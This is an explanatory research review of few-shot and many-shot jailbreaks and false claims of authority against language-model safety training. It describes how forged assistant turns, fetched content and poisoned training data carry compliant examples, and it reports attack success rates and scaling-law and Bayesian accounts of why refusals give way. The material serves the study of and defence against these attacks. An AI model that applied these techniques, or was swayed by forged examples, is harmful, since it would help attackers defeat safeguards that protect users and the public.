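# Harmful Examples and False Claims of Authority as Attacks on the Safety Training of Language Models

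## What are these attacks, and what do they act on?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Companies turn these models into assistants by training them further on conversations, partly to teach them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. The refusals are learned, and text in the prompt (the input that the model continues) can weaken them without changing the model itself. Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can have this effect, as can a claim that an expert, an official or a security professional is making or endorsing the request.

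### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text, although the user sees an exchange between two parties. The sequence usually begins with a system message, in which the company deploying the model sets out the assistant's task and limits. The user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies then alternate, and the model writes the next reply. Anthropic trains its Claude models on alternating turns like these, according to the reference page for its API, the interface through which other software calls a model. When the model works as an agent that can search the web or run programs, the results of those actions are added to the same sequence.

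By default, the caller sends the whole conversation history with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, and can write the earlier assistant messages instead of using Claude's actual replies. This is convenient for developers, but it also means that the model has no record of its own for checking whether it wrote the replies attributed to it.

Role markers are special tokens that separate the parties' messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines special tokens as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure and no linguistic content. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families mark the same role with entirely different token sequences. Some families also lack a role that others have. In the experiments of *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Llama and Qwen models received a system message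 asking for safe and respectful answers, but Google's Gemma 2 did not because its format has no system role.

The markers also indicate which messages take priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order, in which system messages outrank user messages and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. OpenAI's Chain of Command is a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

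The markers enforce that order imperfectly. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, a flaw that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compare to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on identical text under different markers to identify, from a model's internal states, which role it assigned to a passage. When they then tested passages whose style contradicted their marker, the model mostly assigned the role that matched the style. For example, it represents a passage that sounds like its own reasoning as reasoning, even when the markers label it as a user's message. The markers still have some effect. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery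 (2025) found that attacks on one small Llama model were much less effective when the attacker had to imitate the markers instead of using the real ones.

### What safety training adds

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text from the internet. The pretrained model has a wide range of abilities and tendencies, some of them unwanted. Vassilev and colleagues describe the usual remedy, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a small, high-quality set of ideal assistant responses. People then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly.

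Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It makes harmful answers less likely but does not reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining, so Vassilev and colleagues warn of attackers who try to recover abilities that fine-tuning had curbed. Developers may also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic trains Claude using a long document it calls a constitution, and concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

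A model learns about each role from the text that appears in that role during training. As Ackerman and Panickssery describe it, system messages in training never ask for anything bad, and the assistant obeys them in the conversations that earn a high reward. User messages and tool results come from outside and may contain anything, from typing errors to harmful requests. Text under the assistant marker is mostly the model's own output, which is helpful and stays within limits. A forged assistant reply therefore appears in a role where the model saw almost nothing but acceptable conduct during training, which presumably gave it little reason to distrust text there.

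### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt alone, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, if a prompt contains "house" followed by "maison", "dog" followed by "chien", and then "tree" on its own, a capable model will answer "arbre" without being told to translate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made this ability widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3.

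Each pair is a demonstration, or shot. A prompt with *k* demonstrations has the form *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*, where each *x*ᵢ is an input, each *y*ᵢ is its answer, and the final *x* is the input the model has to answer. Brown and colleagues compared prompts with an instruction and no demonstrations (zero-shot), prompts with one demonstration, and few-shot prompts with as many as would fit in GPT-3's context window, typically 10 to 100. The context window is the longest input a model can take, and GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Across their tests, larger models tended to gain more from demonstrations.

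Brown and colleagues chose terms that left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that it met in pretraining. Ackerman and Panickssery say that the mechanism is still being actively researched. Demonstrations are useful because they let a user control the form and content of an answer more precisely than a description might, so a defence that stopped models from following them would make models considerably less useful. When Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model to resist harmful demonstrations, they checked that it could still work out an unexplained rule from examples, using strings of ones and zeros labelled "even" or "odd".

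### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. A few-shot attack uses in-context learning to do this. The attacker writes a prompt with a handful of demonstrations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as the In-Context Attack. The demonstrations can be unrelated to the final request, because the attacker hopes the model will copy the assistant's willingness to comply rather than a specific task.

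A many-shot attack uses tens to hundreds of these demonstrations, which became possible only when context windows grew longer. Ackerman and Panickssery had 8,192 tokens available, four times GPT-3's limit, and could reliably fit at most 49 harmful questions with their answers. They credit Anil and colleagues with identifying the attack. It worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, so it does not depend on one company's format or training.

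Researchers usually measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that get an answer a judge labels harmful. The judge is often another language model. Some researchers also record the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6 and a probability of one half gives about 0.7, so a lower value means the model is more likely to write the answer. They can use it to detect that an attack is making a harmful answer more likely before the model gives one.

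A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so over-refusal, the declining of legitimate requests, also needs to be measured. Ackerman and Panickssery took prompts from OR-Bench, a collection made for this purpose: 200 that deserve a refusal and 200 that look toxic but are harmless. They had a language model count the refusals in each group before and after applying their training method.

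### Three meanings of authority

An attacker who uses authority framing presents a request as coming from, or approved by, an expert, an official or an institution. These parties are quite different, so results for claims about one may not hold for claims about another.

A credential claim is a user's unverified statement about their own profession or authorisation. For example, a user might say that they are a nurse, or that a client has hired them to test its network. The people behind a 2025 espionage campaign made such a claim when they posed as security professionals.

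In an attributed endorsement, the user may claim no authority of their own, only that an absent party, such as a professor, a ministry or a safety institute, has approved the request. The absent party can even be the model's developer. In its constitution, Anthropic instructs Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company, because people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate the model.

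An assigned persona is a role that the prompt gives the model, such as a senior physician or a character with no scruples. Vassilev and colleagues list role-play among the established techniques for jailbreaks. Telling the model to answer as a physician asserts nothing about the user, so it differs from a user's claim to be a physician, which leaves the model's role unchanged.

All of these have honest uses. Under Anthropic's constitution, an operator (a company or person that builds on Claude through the API) may give Claude a persona or tell it to trust what users say about their occupation. Without such an instruction, Claude should treat the user as a relatively, but not unconditionally, trusted adult member of the public. Operators get somewhat more latitude than users, partly because they have accepted Anthropic's usage policies and, by doing so, taken responsibility for how their product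 uses the model. A user who states a job title has not taken on comparable responsibility.

### Where harmful examples can sit

The most direct place for an attack is the prompt that the attacker submits. Vassilev and colleagues call the necessary capability query access, and anyone with an account has it. How much of the prompt an attacker controls depends on how they reach the model. Someone who calls a model through an API such as Anthropic's can write earlier assistant replies, which arrive under genuine role markers. In an ordinary chat window, attackers control only the text of their own message, so they have to embed an imitation dialogue inside it. A company that hosts a model can strip real markers from what users type, but attackers respond by inventing plausible substitutes.

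Providers have partly restricted callers' ability to write the model's side of a conversation. In a prefill, the caller writes the beginning of a reply and the model continues it. Anthropic accepts prefills for Claude 4.5 and earlier models but rejects them for later ones. It still allows callers to write earlier assistant turns in the conversation.

Harmful examples can also sit in material that the system fetches or stores. Many applications search the web or a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt, and some agents save notes in one session and load them in another. The attacker then needs what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to change a page or document that the model will later receive. The user may be innocent. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions inside fetched content as information, not commands. But a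 harmful example may contain no instructions, so this rule covers it only by extension.

The remaining place is training data. Developers collect text from so many sources that an outsider can plant some of it, for example by buying a lapsed web domain that a published dataset still points to and replacing the content. Outsiders can also tamper with later stages of training, since developers sometimes draw instruction data and human feedback from many contributors. A poisoned example that the model is trained on alters its weights, so it can affect every user of the finished model, whereas a demonstration in a prompt affects only the conversations that contain it.

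People who can modify a model, because its weights are public or its provider sells fine-tuning, may be able to train away its refusals, so they have less need for persuasive prompts. Prompt attacks matter most for models that companies keep on their own servers, where outsiders can only send text.

### What the two attacks have in common

A run of compliant replies is evidence that the assistant in this conversation answers such requests, and a job title or an official's approval is evidence that this request deserves an answer. Both kinds of evidence are often genuine, because developers write sample replies and nurses ask about overdoses, so a model that disregarded them would serve many people badly. But the model cannot check either kind. It has no log of what it actually wrote earlier, and even an agent that can look up a nurse's name on a public register cannot tell whether that nurse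 is the one typing. An operator can verify a login or a licence and record the result in the system message, but the model still has to take that message on trust.

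## How strongly do harmful examples change a model's answers?

Two hundred compliant replies in a prompt are much stronger evidence that an assistant answers harmful requests than one is, and measured success rates mostly rise with the number of replies. In tests on models released in 2023, one example had little effect and ten or twenty were often enough to get a harmful answer, though one of the most resistant models kept refusing until the prompt contained dozens. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figures don't describe current ones, but much of what is publicly known about how the effect grows still comes from those tests.

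### A handful of demonstrations

Wei and colleagues built their demonstrations from 20 requests picked at random from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests. They got harmful answers to these requests by running an automated attack on Vicuna, a small open model. They then placed between 1 and 20 of these pairs of requests and answers before a new request. They tested versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen with about 7 billion weights each, and the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They ran the experiment three times and averaged the results.

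With no demonstrations, Vicuna complied with 1% of the AdvBench requests and the other models with none. One demonstration raised Vicuna's rate to 8% and barely changed the other models' rates. With five, Vicuna complied with 45% of requests, Qwen with 43%, Llama 2 with 12% and GPT-4 with 1%. With ten, the rates were 87% for Vicuna, 58% for Llama 2, 50% for Qwen and 46% for GPT-4, so a test limited to five demonstrations would have largely missed GPT-4's vulnerability. GPT-4, which accepted longer prompts, reached 79% with 15 demonstrations and 81% with 20.

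The change was smaller on HarmBench, a later collection of harmful requests, partly because the models already answered some of these without any attack. GPT-4's rate rose from 11% to 65% with 20 demonstrations. Llama 2's rose from 3% to 19% with one demonstration and to 50% with ten. Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens had room for only ten demonstrations because its standard system message is very long, and Vicuna and Qwen had room for only 15. The highest published rates for these small models were therefore measured with a full prompt, and more demonstrations might have raised them further.

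Few-shot attacks also compared well with more laborious methods. The best alternative that Wei and colleagues listed for GPT-4 on HarmBench succeeded on 43% of requests, and it needs a second language model to keep rewriting each request until a version works. On five open models, harmful demonstrations succeeded on about 60% of requests on average, similar to an attack that needs access to the model's weights and hundreds of rounds of computation. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* that optimised few-shot prompts also worked on models with added protections.

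### Hundreds of demonstrations

Longer context windows made much longer prompts possible. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's public summary of its research, reports that the typical window held around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and that some models' windows held a million or more a little over a year later. Anil, Durmus and colleagues presented the full study, also titled *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Most of their experiments attacked Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model from 2023.

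The researchers needed too much harmful text to write by hand, so they generated it with a model that had been trained to follow instructions but never trained to refuse. They shuffled its questions and answers, formatted them as a conversation, and sent them with the real request in a single query.

The study covered behaviours that varied widely in seriousness. For the most serious, the team generated about 10,000 questions that break AI companies' usage policies and reviewed a sample by hand. Another set contained yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and the attack succeeded if the model claimed the trait. In the last set, the questions were harmless, but the assistant in the demonstrations answered them with insults.

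Anil and colleagues published exact rates for the policy-breaking requests. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer in each category, as measured by a classifier that detects refusals.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
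| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

With eight demonstrations or fewer, the attack almost always failed. (One harmful answer in 256 attempts would give a rate of 0.4%.) Success became common between 32 and 64 demonstrations and was still increasing at 205, when the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. With 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 still withheld a harmful answer from about six in ten violent or hateful requests and from more than a quarter of the deceptive ones. A figure caption in the paper describes the attack as working consistently at 256 demonstrations, which is too strong for these requests if the rates there are similar to those at 205. The remaining failures should give a provider little reassurance, because an attacker can try again with different demonstrations.

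The attack's success rate came much closer to 100% on the milder behaviours. Claude 2.0 claimed the malign traits almost every time once the prompt contained more than 128 demonstrations. About eight demonstrations were enough to make it insult users more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. Safety training is probably less effective here because claiming a trait in a yes-or-no answer gives nobody dangerous information, and the users in the insult test had asked for nothing harmful.

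This difference matters for the claim that the attack works across companies. Anil and colleagues used the personality questions to compare Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give answers displaying psychopathy close to 100% of the time. That is good evidence that long runs of examples can override the usual character of many assistants, but weaker evidence that all five would have given detailed help with a crime at the same prompt length.

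Another part of the same team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and 200 HarmBench requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best other attack in HarmBench's published results for that model. The rate rose to around 40% when they phrased the requests in the demonstrations as other known jailbreaks. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain the original findings, although both sets of results come from the same team and the same model.

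### What the demonstrations have to contain

Attackers cannot easily write sample answers containing information they don't have, so Anil and colleagues tested demonstrations on subjects other than that of the real request. When the request concerned deception, demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category did not work, but demonstrations drawn from every category except deception worked as well as matching ones. In most other categories, mismatched demonstrations were less effective than matching ones, though success still rose with the number of demonstrations. Variety seems to matter because a broad set of examples suggests that the assistant answers anything, rather than only that it tolerates one kind of harm, such as discriminatory remarks.

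On the insult questions, the attack still worked when the researchers swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes appeared to make it more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery got weaker results with imitation role markers, but they used a different model and different substitutes for the markers. A provider therefore cannot assume that stripping genuine markers from user input will have the same effect on every system.

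Attackers can also combine demonstrations with other jailbreaks. Anil and colleagues added a known jailbreak that pits the model's helpfulness against its caution to each question-and-answer pair and to the final request. This raised the probability of a harmful answer to requests about regulated goods and services at every prompt length they tried, so an attacker could reach the same success rate with fewer demonstrations.

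### A curve that predicts the effect

To follow the attack even where success rates were near zero, Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers, averaged over many requests. It fell in a regular way as they increased the number of demonstrations, *n*:

negative log-likelihood = *C* · *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

This is a power law (one quantity varies with another raised to a fixed power) with a constant, *K*, added. *C* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent *α* (alpha) sets how quickly it falls. *K* is the floor that the curve approaches as the prompt gets longer. If *K* is zero, the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and researchers can extend that line to estimate how many demonstrations an attack would need.

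As an example with invented numbers, suppose that *C* is 10, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is zero. Dividing 10 by the square root of the number of demonstrations, then raising *e* (about 2.718) to minus the result, gives the probability of the answer.

| Demonstrations | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
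| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

Each fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the negative log-likelihood. Even though this pattern stays the same throughout, the probability barely moves at first and then climbs quickly. The measured rates for Claude 2.0 similarly change very little up to eight demonstrations and rise steeply later. A test that stops at a few demonstrations can therefore miss an attack that is already gaining strength.

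If the exponent *α* were 0.25 and the other values stayed the same, it would take 256 demonstrations to reach the 8% probability that 16 reach in the table. If the curve had a floor, with *K* at 1, the probability could never exceed about 37%. An effective protection would have to flatten the curve or raise its floor, but Anil and colleagues report that the fine-tuning they tried mainly shifted its starting height.

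The formula gives an infinite value at zero demonstrations. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose replacing *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*₀, where *n*₀ is another constant (they write it as *n* with a subscript *c*). This version stays finite at zero and fitted their measurements on personality questions well even with few demonstrations. They concede that it may fit better simply because it has one more adjustable number.

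Converting the value into a probability, as in the invented example, is also useful only for short answers. The measured values for the policy-breaking requests were in the hundreds, because any particular wording of a long answer is extremely improbable even from a fully cooperative model. Claude 2.0 could still give some harmful answer most of the time because such an answer can be worded in countless ways.

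In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the negative log-likelihood for one Llama 3.1 model fell steadily as they added demonstrations, while its rate of harmful answers stayed close to zero over most of the range. They also note that long prompts tend to lower the negative log-likelihood whatever their content. A fall in this measure is therefore an early warning, and only the model's answers can confirm that the attack works.

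### Larger models and ordinary learning

Anil and colleagues compared Claude 2.0 models of several sizes and found that the larger ones generally needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. The larger models' curves also fell faster, with a higher exponent. This is surprising, because one would expect a more capable model to be better at recognising the trick.

In a further analysis in the paper, however, a formula with the same exponent for every model size fit the results well, with size affecting only the floor. This analysis used an older family of models, with up to 52 billion weights, and two ordinary tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. The same formula did not fit the results for the psychopathy questions. Larger models did better with a given number of examples in both analyses, but whether they also gained more from each additional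 example seems to depend on the task. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence from outside Anthropic for the effect of size. Their smallest Llama and Qwen models generally produced fewer harmful answers after harmful demonstrations than larger models from the same families.

The effect of harmful examples resembles ordinary in-context learning in more than its dependence on size. Anil and colleagues gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six harmless question sets, covering logic, common sense and general knowledge. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also followed power laws. They take this as some evidence that related mechanisms cause both effects. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because quite different processes can produce curves of the same form.

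### What newer tests add

Anthropic wrote in its 2024 summary that it had briefed other developers before publishing and had already put some protections in place. Results for Claude 2.0 therefore cannot be assumed to hold for current systems, and the newer measurements are fewer and less consistent.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own attack with a many-shot attack on 80 HarmBench requests. The many-shot attack roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers from two models, compared with asking them directly. The rate rose from 23% to 50% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 23.7% to 45% for Llama 3.1. It barely changed for Qwen2.5, going from 23.7% to 22.5%, and fell from 58% to 12.5% for a newer version of Mistral 7B.

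Anil and colleagues had near-perfect success on an earlier Mistral 7B, but their test required only a yes or a no. Shah and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer fulfilled the harmful request. In their tests, long harmless prompts made Mistral refuse less often but also made it worse at completing the task. That weakness may explain Mistral's poor result after many demonstrations.

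Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer, and the early experiments did not separate the two effects. Kim and colleagues separated them by filling a window of about 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 50 clearly harmful requests and five random orderings of the examples. The attacks' success depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples. In many runs, it peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and then recovered near the maximum length.

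More surprisingly, harmless questions and answers worked as well as harmful ones on the Llama models, and often better. Even meaningless placeholder text could work. But these prompts also opened with an instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied, so the results do not establish that the harmful content of the demonstrations hardly matters. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, the models largely resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Their experiments therefore show convincingly that long prompts can weaken a model's resistance to another jailbreak, but provide less evidence about the effect of harmful demonstrations on their own.

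The demonstrations may also have been unusually weak. Kim and colleagues took them from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack may depend on patterns the model has not seen before. This might also explain why they found no consistent advantage in mixing topics. In a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, harmful examples did raise the rate of harmful answers and harmless examples did not, as in-context learning would predict.

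Shah and colleagues' own method surrounds a harmful request with long, harmless text on a related subject, so it also helps test whether length alone explains the effect. It did better than harmful demonstrations on Llama 3.1 (58.8% against 45%) but worse on Gemini 2.0 Flash (28.8% against 50%). The comparison is imperfect because the two methods also place the request in different positions, but the Gemini result is hard to explain by length alone. Most likely, length and harmful content both contribute, in proportions that vary between models.

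Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may respond differently. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models on arithmetic and harder mathematical problems. Each prompt contained a passage that the model was told to ignore, which the researchers filled with demonstrations meant to produce a specific wrong answer, such as 42. Longer attacks generally succeeded more often, but the success rate fell as the models spent more computation on reasoning.

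That is encouraging, but a sum has one correct answer, and the model was explicitly told to ignore the passage. Whether a request is harmful is often less clear. Zaremba and colleagues had a language model search for ways to phrase harmful requests. It often found wording that did not clearly break the rules, and extra reasoning did not reliably stop those attacks. The arithmetic results therefore do not show how a reasoning model would respond to a long run of harmful demonstrations.

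A search found no many-shot success rates for leading models released in late 2025 or 2026, and the most recent model with a result is Gemini 2.0 Flash. The nearest evidence comes from a study of jailbreaks in general, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, in which Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and measured how much worse the models then performed on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. These averages do not measure how often a long series of harmful examples would get past Opus 4.6's refusals, but they suggest that the loss of ability that probably weakened the attack on Mistral 7B would protect a stronger model much less.

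## Why does safety training give way to examples in the prompt?

A model that refuses a harmful request when it appears alone may answer it after a hundred examples of an assistant answering similar requests, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The model may infer from the examples what kind of assistant is speaking and continue in character. Processing the examples may change the model's internal activity much as a short round of training would. Or the examples may draw the model's attention away from the safety instruction at the start of the prompt. These explanations are partly compatible, because training-like changes or shifts of attention could be how the model infers what kind of assistant is speaking.

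### Inference about the speaker

Pretraining text contains dialogue by many kinds of people, so a model predicts it better if it can infer from the early lines what kind of person is talking. Ackerman and Panickssery describe many-shot attacks as a series of examples of an "assistant" persona behaving as if already jailbroken. On this account, safety training makes a careful assistant the default, and each example of the assistant complying with a harmful request is evidence that this conversation has a less careful one.

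Bayes' rule gives the weight that such evidence should have. For a compliant assistant *C* and a refusing assistant *R*, it reads:

P(*C* | examples) / P(*R* | examples) = P(*C*) / P(*R*) × P(examples | *C*) / P(examples | *R*)

The left side is the odds that the assistant is compliant, given the examples. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before any examples. The last is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the examples are if the assistant is compliant than if it is not. If the examples are independent given the type of assistant, this ratio is the product of the likelihood ratios for each example.

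Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and each example has a likelihood ratio of 3 (both numbers are invented). After *n* examples, the odds are 3ⁿ to 1,000.

| Examples | Odds of a compliant assistant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.027 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.243 | 20% |
| 7 | 2.19 | 69% |
| 10 | 59 | 98% |
| 14 | 4,783 | 99.98% |

Under this rule, lowering the prior odds further adds little protection. If further training cut them a thousandfold, to one in a million, the attacker would need 13 examples instead of seven to make the compliant assistant the more probable one. Training that made each example less persuasive would help far more. With the original prior odds and a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the attacker would need 73 examples.

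Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested whether real training mainly changes the prior. They used Bayes' rule to derive a formula for the probability of the next answer after *n* examples, then fitted it to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 with and without instruction training. Instruction training lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour, both on HarmBench requests and on three personality tests. But with enough examples, the fitted probability of harmful behaviour still rose and levelled off near its maximum. Anil and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning mainly changed where the curve started.

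Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, so they could compare the fitted values with the true ones. They then fine-tuned the models on one source, as a stand-in for safety training. After a certain amount of training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that source, and larger models needed more training before this happened. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts instead also made the models worse at predicting the sources themselves. Post-training can therefore affect more than the prior, although in this experiment it also worsened the models' predictions for the preferred source.

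### Why the measured curves rise so slowly

If each example updated the model independently, compliance should go from rare to near-certain within a few examples, as it does between the third and the tenth in the invented case. The compliance rates that Anil and colleagues published for Claude 2.0 rose much more gradually. Converted to odds, their rates for violent or hateful requests imply that each example between the 32nd and the 64th multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.04 on average. The multiplier fell to about 1.015 between the 64th and the 128th and to about 1.006 between the 128th and the 205th, whereas independent updates would have kept it constant.

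The negative log-likelihood shows the same mismatch. In the invented case, it falls from 0.38 after seven examples to 0.0002 after 14, a factor of about 1,800. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the number of examples always reduces it by a factor of only 1.4.

One possible reason is that the examples overlap. If the first 50 replies have established that the assistant answers questions about fraud, another reply about fraud adds little. Arora and colleagues allow for weak examples by multiplying *n* by an efficiency coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1, the invented case would need 70 examples instead of seven. A constant coefficient stretches the curve without changing its shape, so it cannot produce a power law. For that, the evidence from each new example would have to shrink as the prompt grew.

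Averaging over prompts could also flatten the curve. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) analyse an attacker who samples answers repeatedly and needs only one to be harmful. If a prompt gets a safe answer with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is *p*ᵏ, which falls exponentially. But *p* varies between prompts. If its values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all *k* attempts fail would be 1/(*k* + 1), which is close to a power law. After nine attempts it would still be 10%, compared with 0.2% for a single prompt with a *p* of one half, because the average increasingly depends on the most resistant prompts. Halder and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law when some prompts come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, and falls exponentially when even the safest prompt has a fixed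 chance of getting a harmful answer.

Their result concerns repeated attempts, so it is only an analogy for repeated demonstrations. But Anil and colleagues also averaged over many requests, which presumably needed different amounts of evidence. The average curve could therefore be shallow even if the curve for each request is steep.

Anil and colleagues suggest a mechanism that doesn't require Bayesian reasoning. In their simplified model, an attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, averages summaries of the demonstrations. This average is noisy when there are few demonstrations, and the effect of the noise on the expected success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. The head also gives some attention to the token that marks the start of the prompt, and that share shrinks at about the same rate. Both effects produce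 a power law. However, the simplified model gives an exponent of 1 for the success rate whatever the size of the network, whereas larger Claude models had higher fitted exponents in one of their analyses. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to later work.

The fitted curves do not settle which formula describes the models better. Across seven Llama and Gemma models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163 and the power law 0.168, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues measured these errors on raw probabilities, where 98% and 99.98% look almost the same. The two formulas differ most in that range, so the comparison could easily miss the difference. On the artificial text, the Bayesian formula better predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062. Arora and colleagues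 conclude that Bayesian inference is compatible with how the models behave, but say they have not proved that the models perform it.

### Narrow examples and broad changes of character

If a model infers a character from its prompt, examples on one subject should affect its answers on others. A person who recommends reckless investments may give reckless advice about friendship too. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. They first observed it in models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, but examples in the prompt alone can also cause it.

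Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of bad advice about either risky finance or extreme sports. The advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users in one condition and, with the same wording, as excerpts from documents to consult in the other. They then asked the model 64 questions, most of them about other topics. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

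The assistant format raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports compared with the document format, where the rate stayed below 1%. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of advice, and the gap appeared every time. It also remained when they kept only the 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine or illegality. On those questions, finance examples produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time as an assistant's replies and 1.1% as documents. One question was about isolation after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off the user's social support after the assistant examples, but recommended gradual language learning and finding a community after the documents.

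This difference is good evidence that the model is making an inference about the speaker. A bad reply from the assistant is evidence of how the assistant will behave next, while a bad document is evidence only about its author. If the effect came simply from exposure to harmful text, it would have appeared in both conditions.

When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to continue the pattern and style of the documents, the rate of misaligned answers on finance rose from 0% to 68.0%, so the text did not have to come from an assistant. The same instruction with safe documents of equal length produced no misaligned answers. The model needed both harmful behaviour to copy and a reason to copy it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts this result as well as any theory about character does.

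Models also differed in how much the source of the text mattered. When told to continue, Gemini copied bad advice about equally from earlier assistant turns and from tool output. Grok 4.1 reached 35.2% on finance when the advice was in assistant turns but stayed below 2% when it came from a tool. Grok apparently treated only the assistant's past replies as examples to follow. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between assistant examples and documents. Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent. An explanation that covers all language models would therefore have to account for why these resisted.

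On Gemini, the finance gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as refusals became more common. This doesn't fit the simple Bayesian rule, under which more examples should always strengthen the conclusion. Perhaps a long run of terrible advice starts to look more like an attack than like the work of a reckless assistant. The two-way calculation leaves out this third hypothesis.

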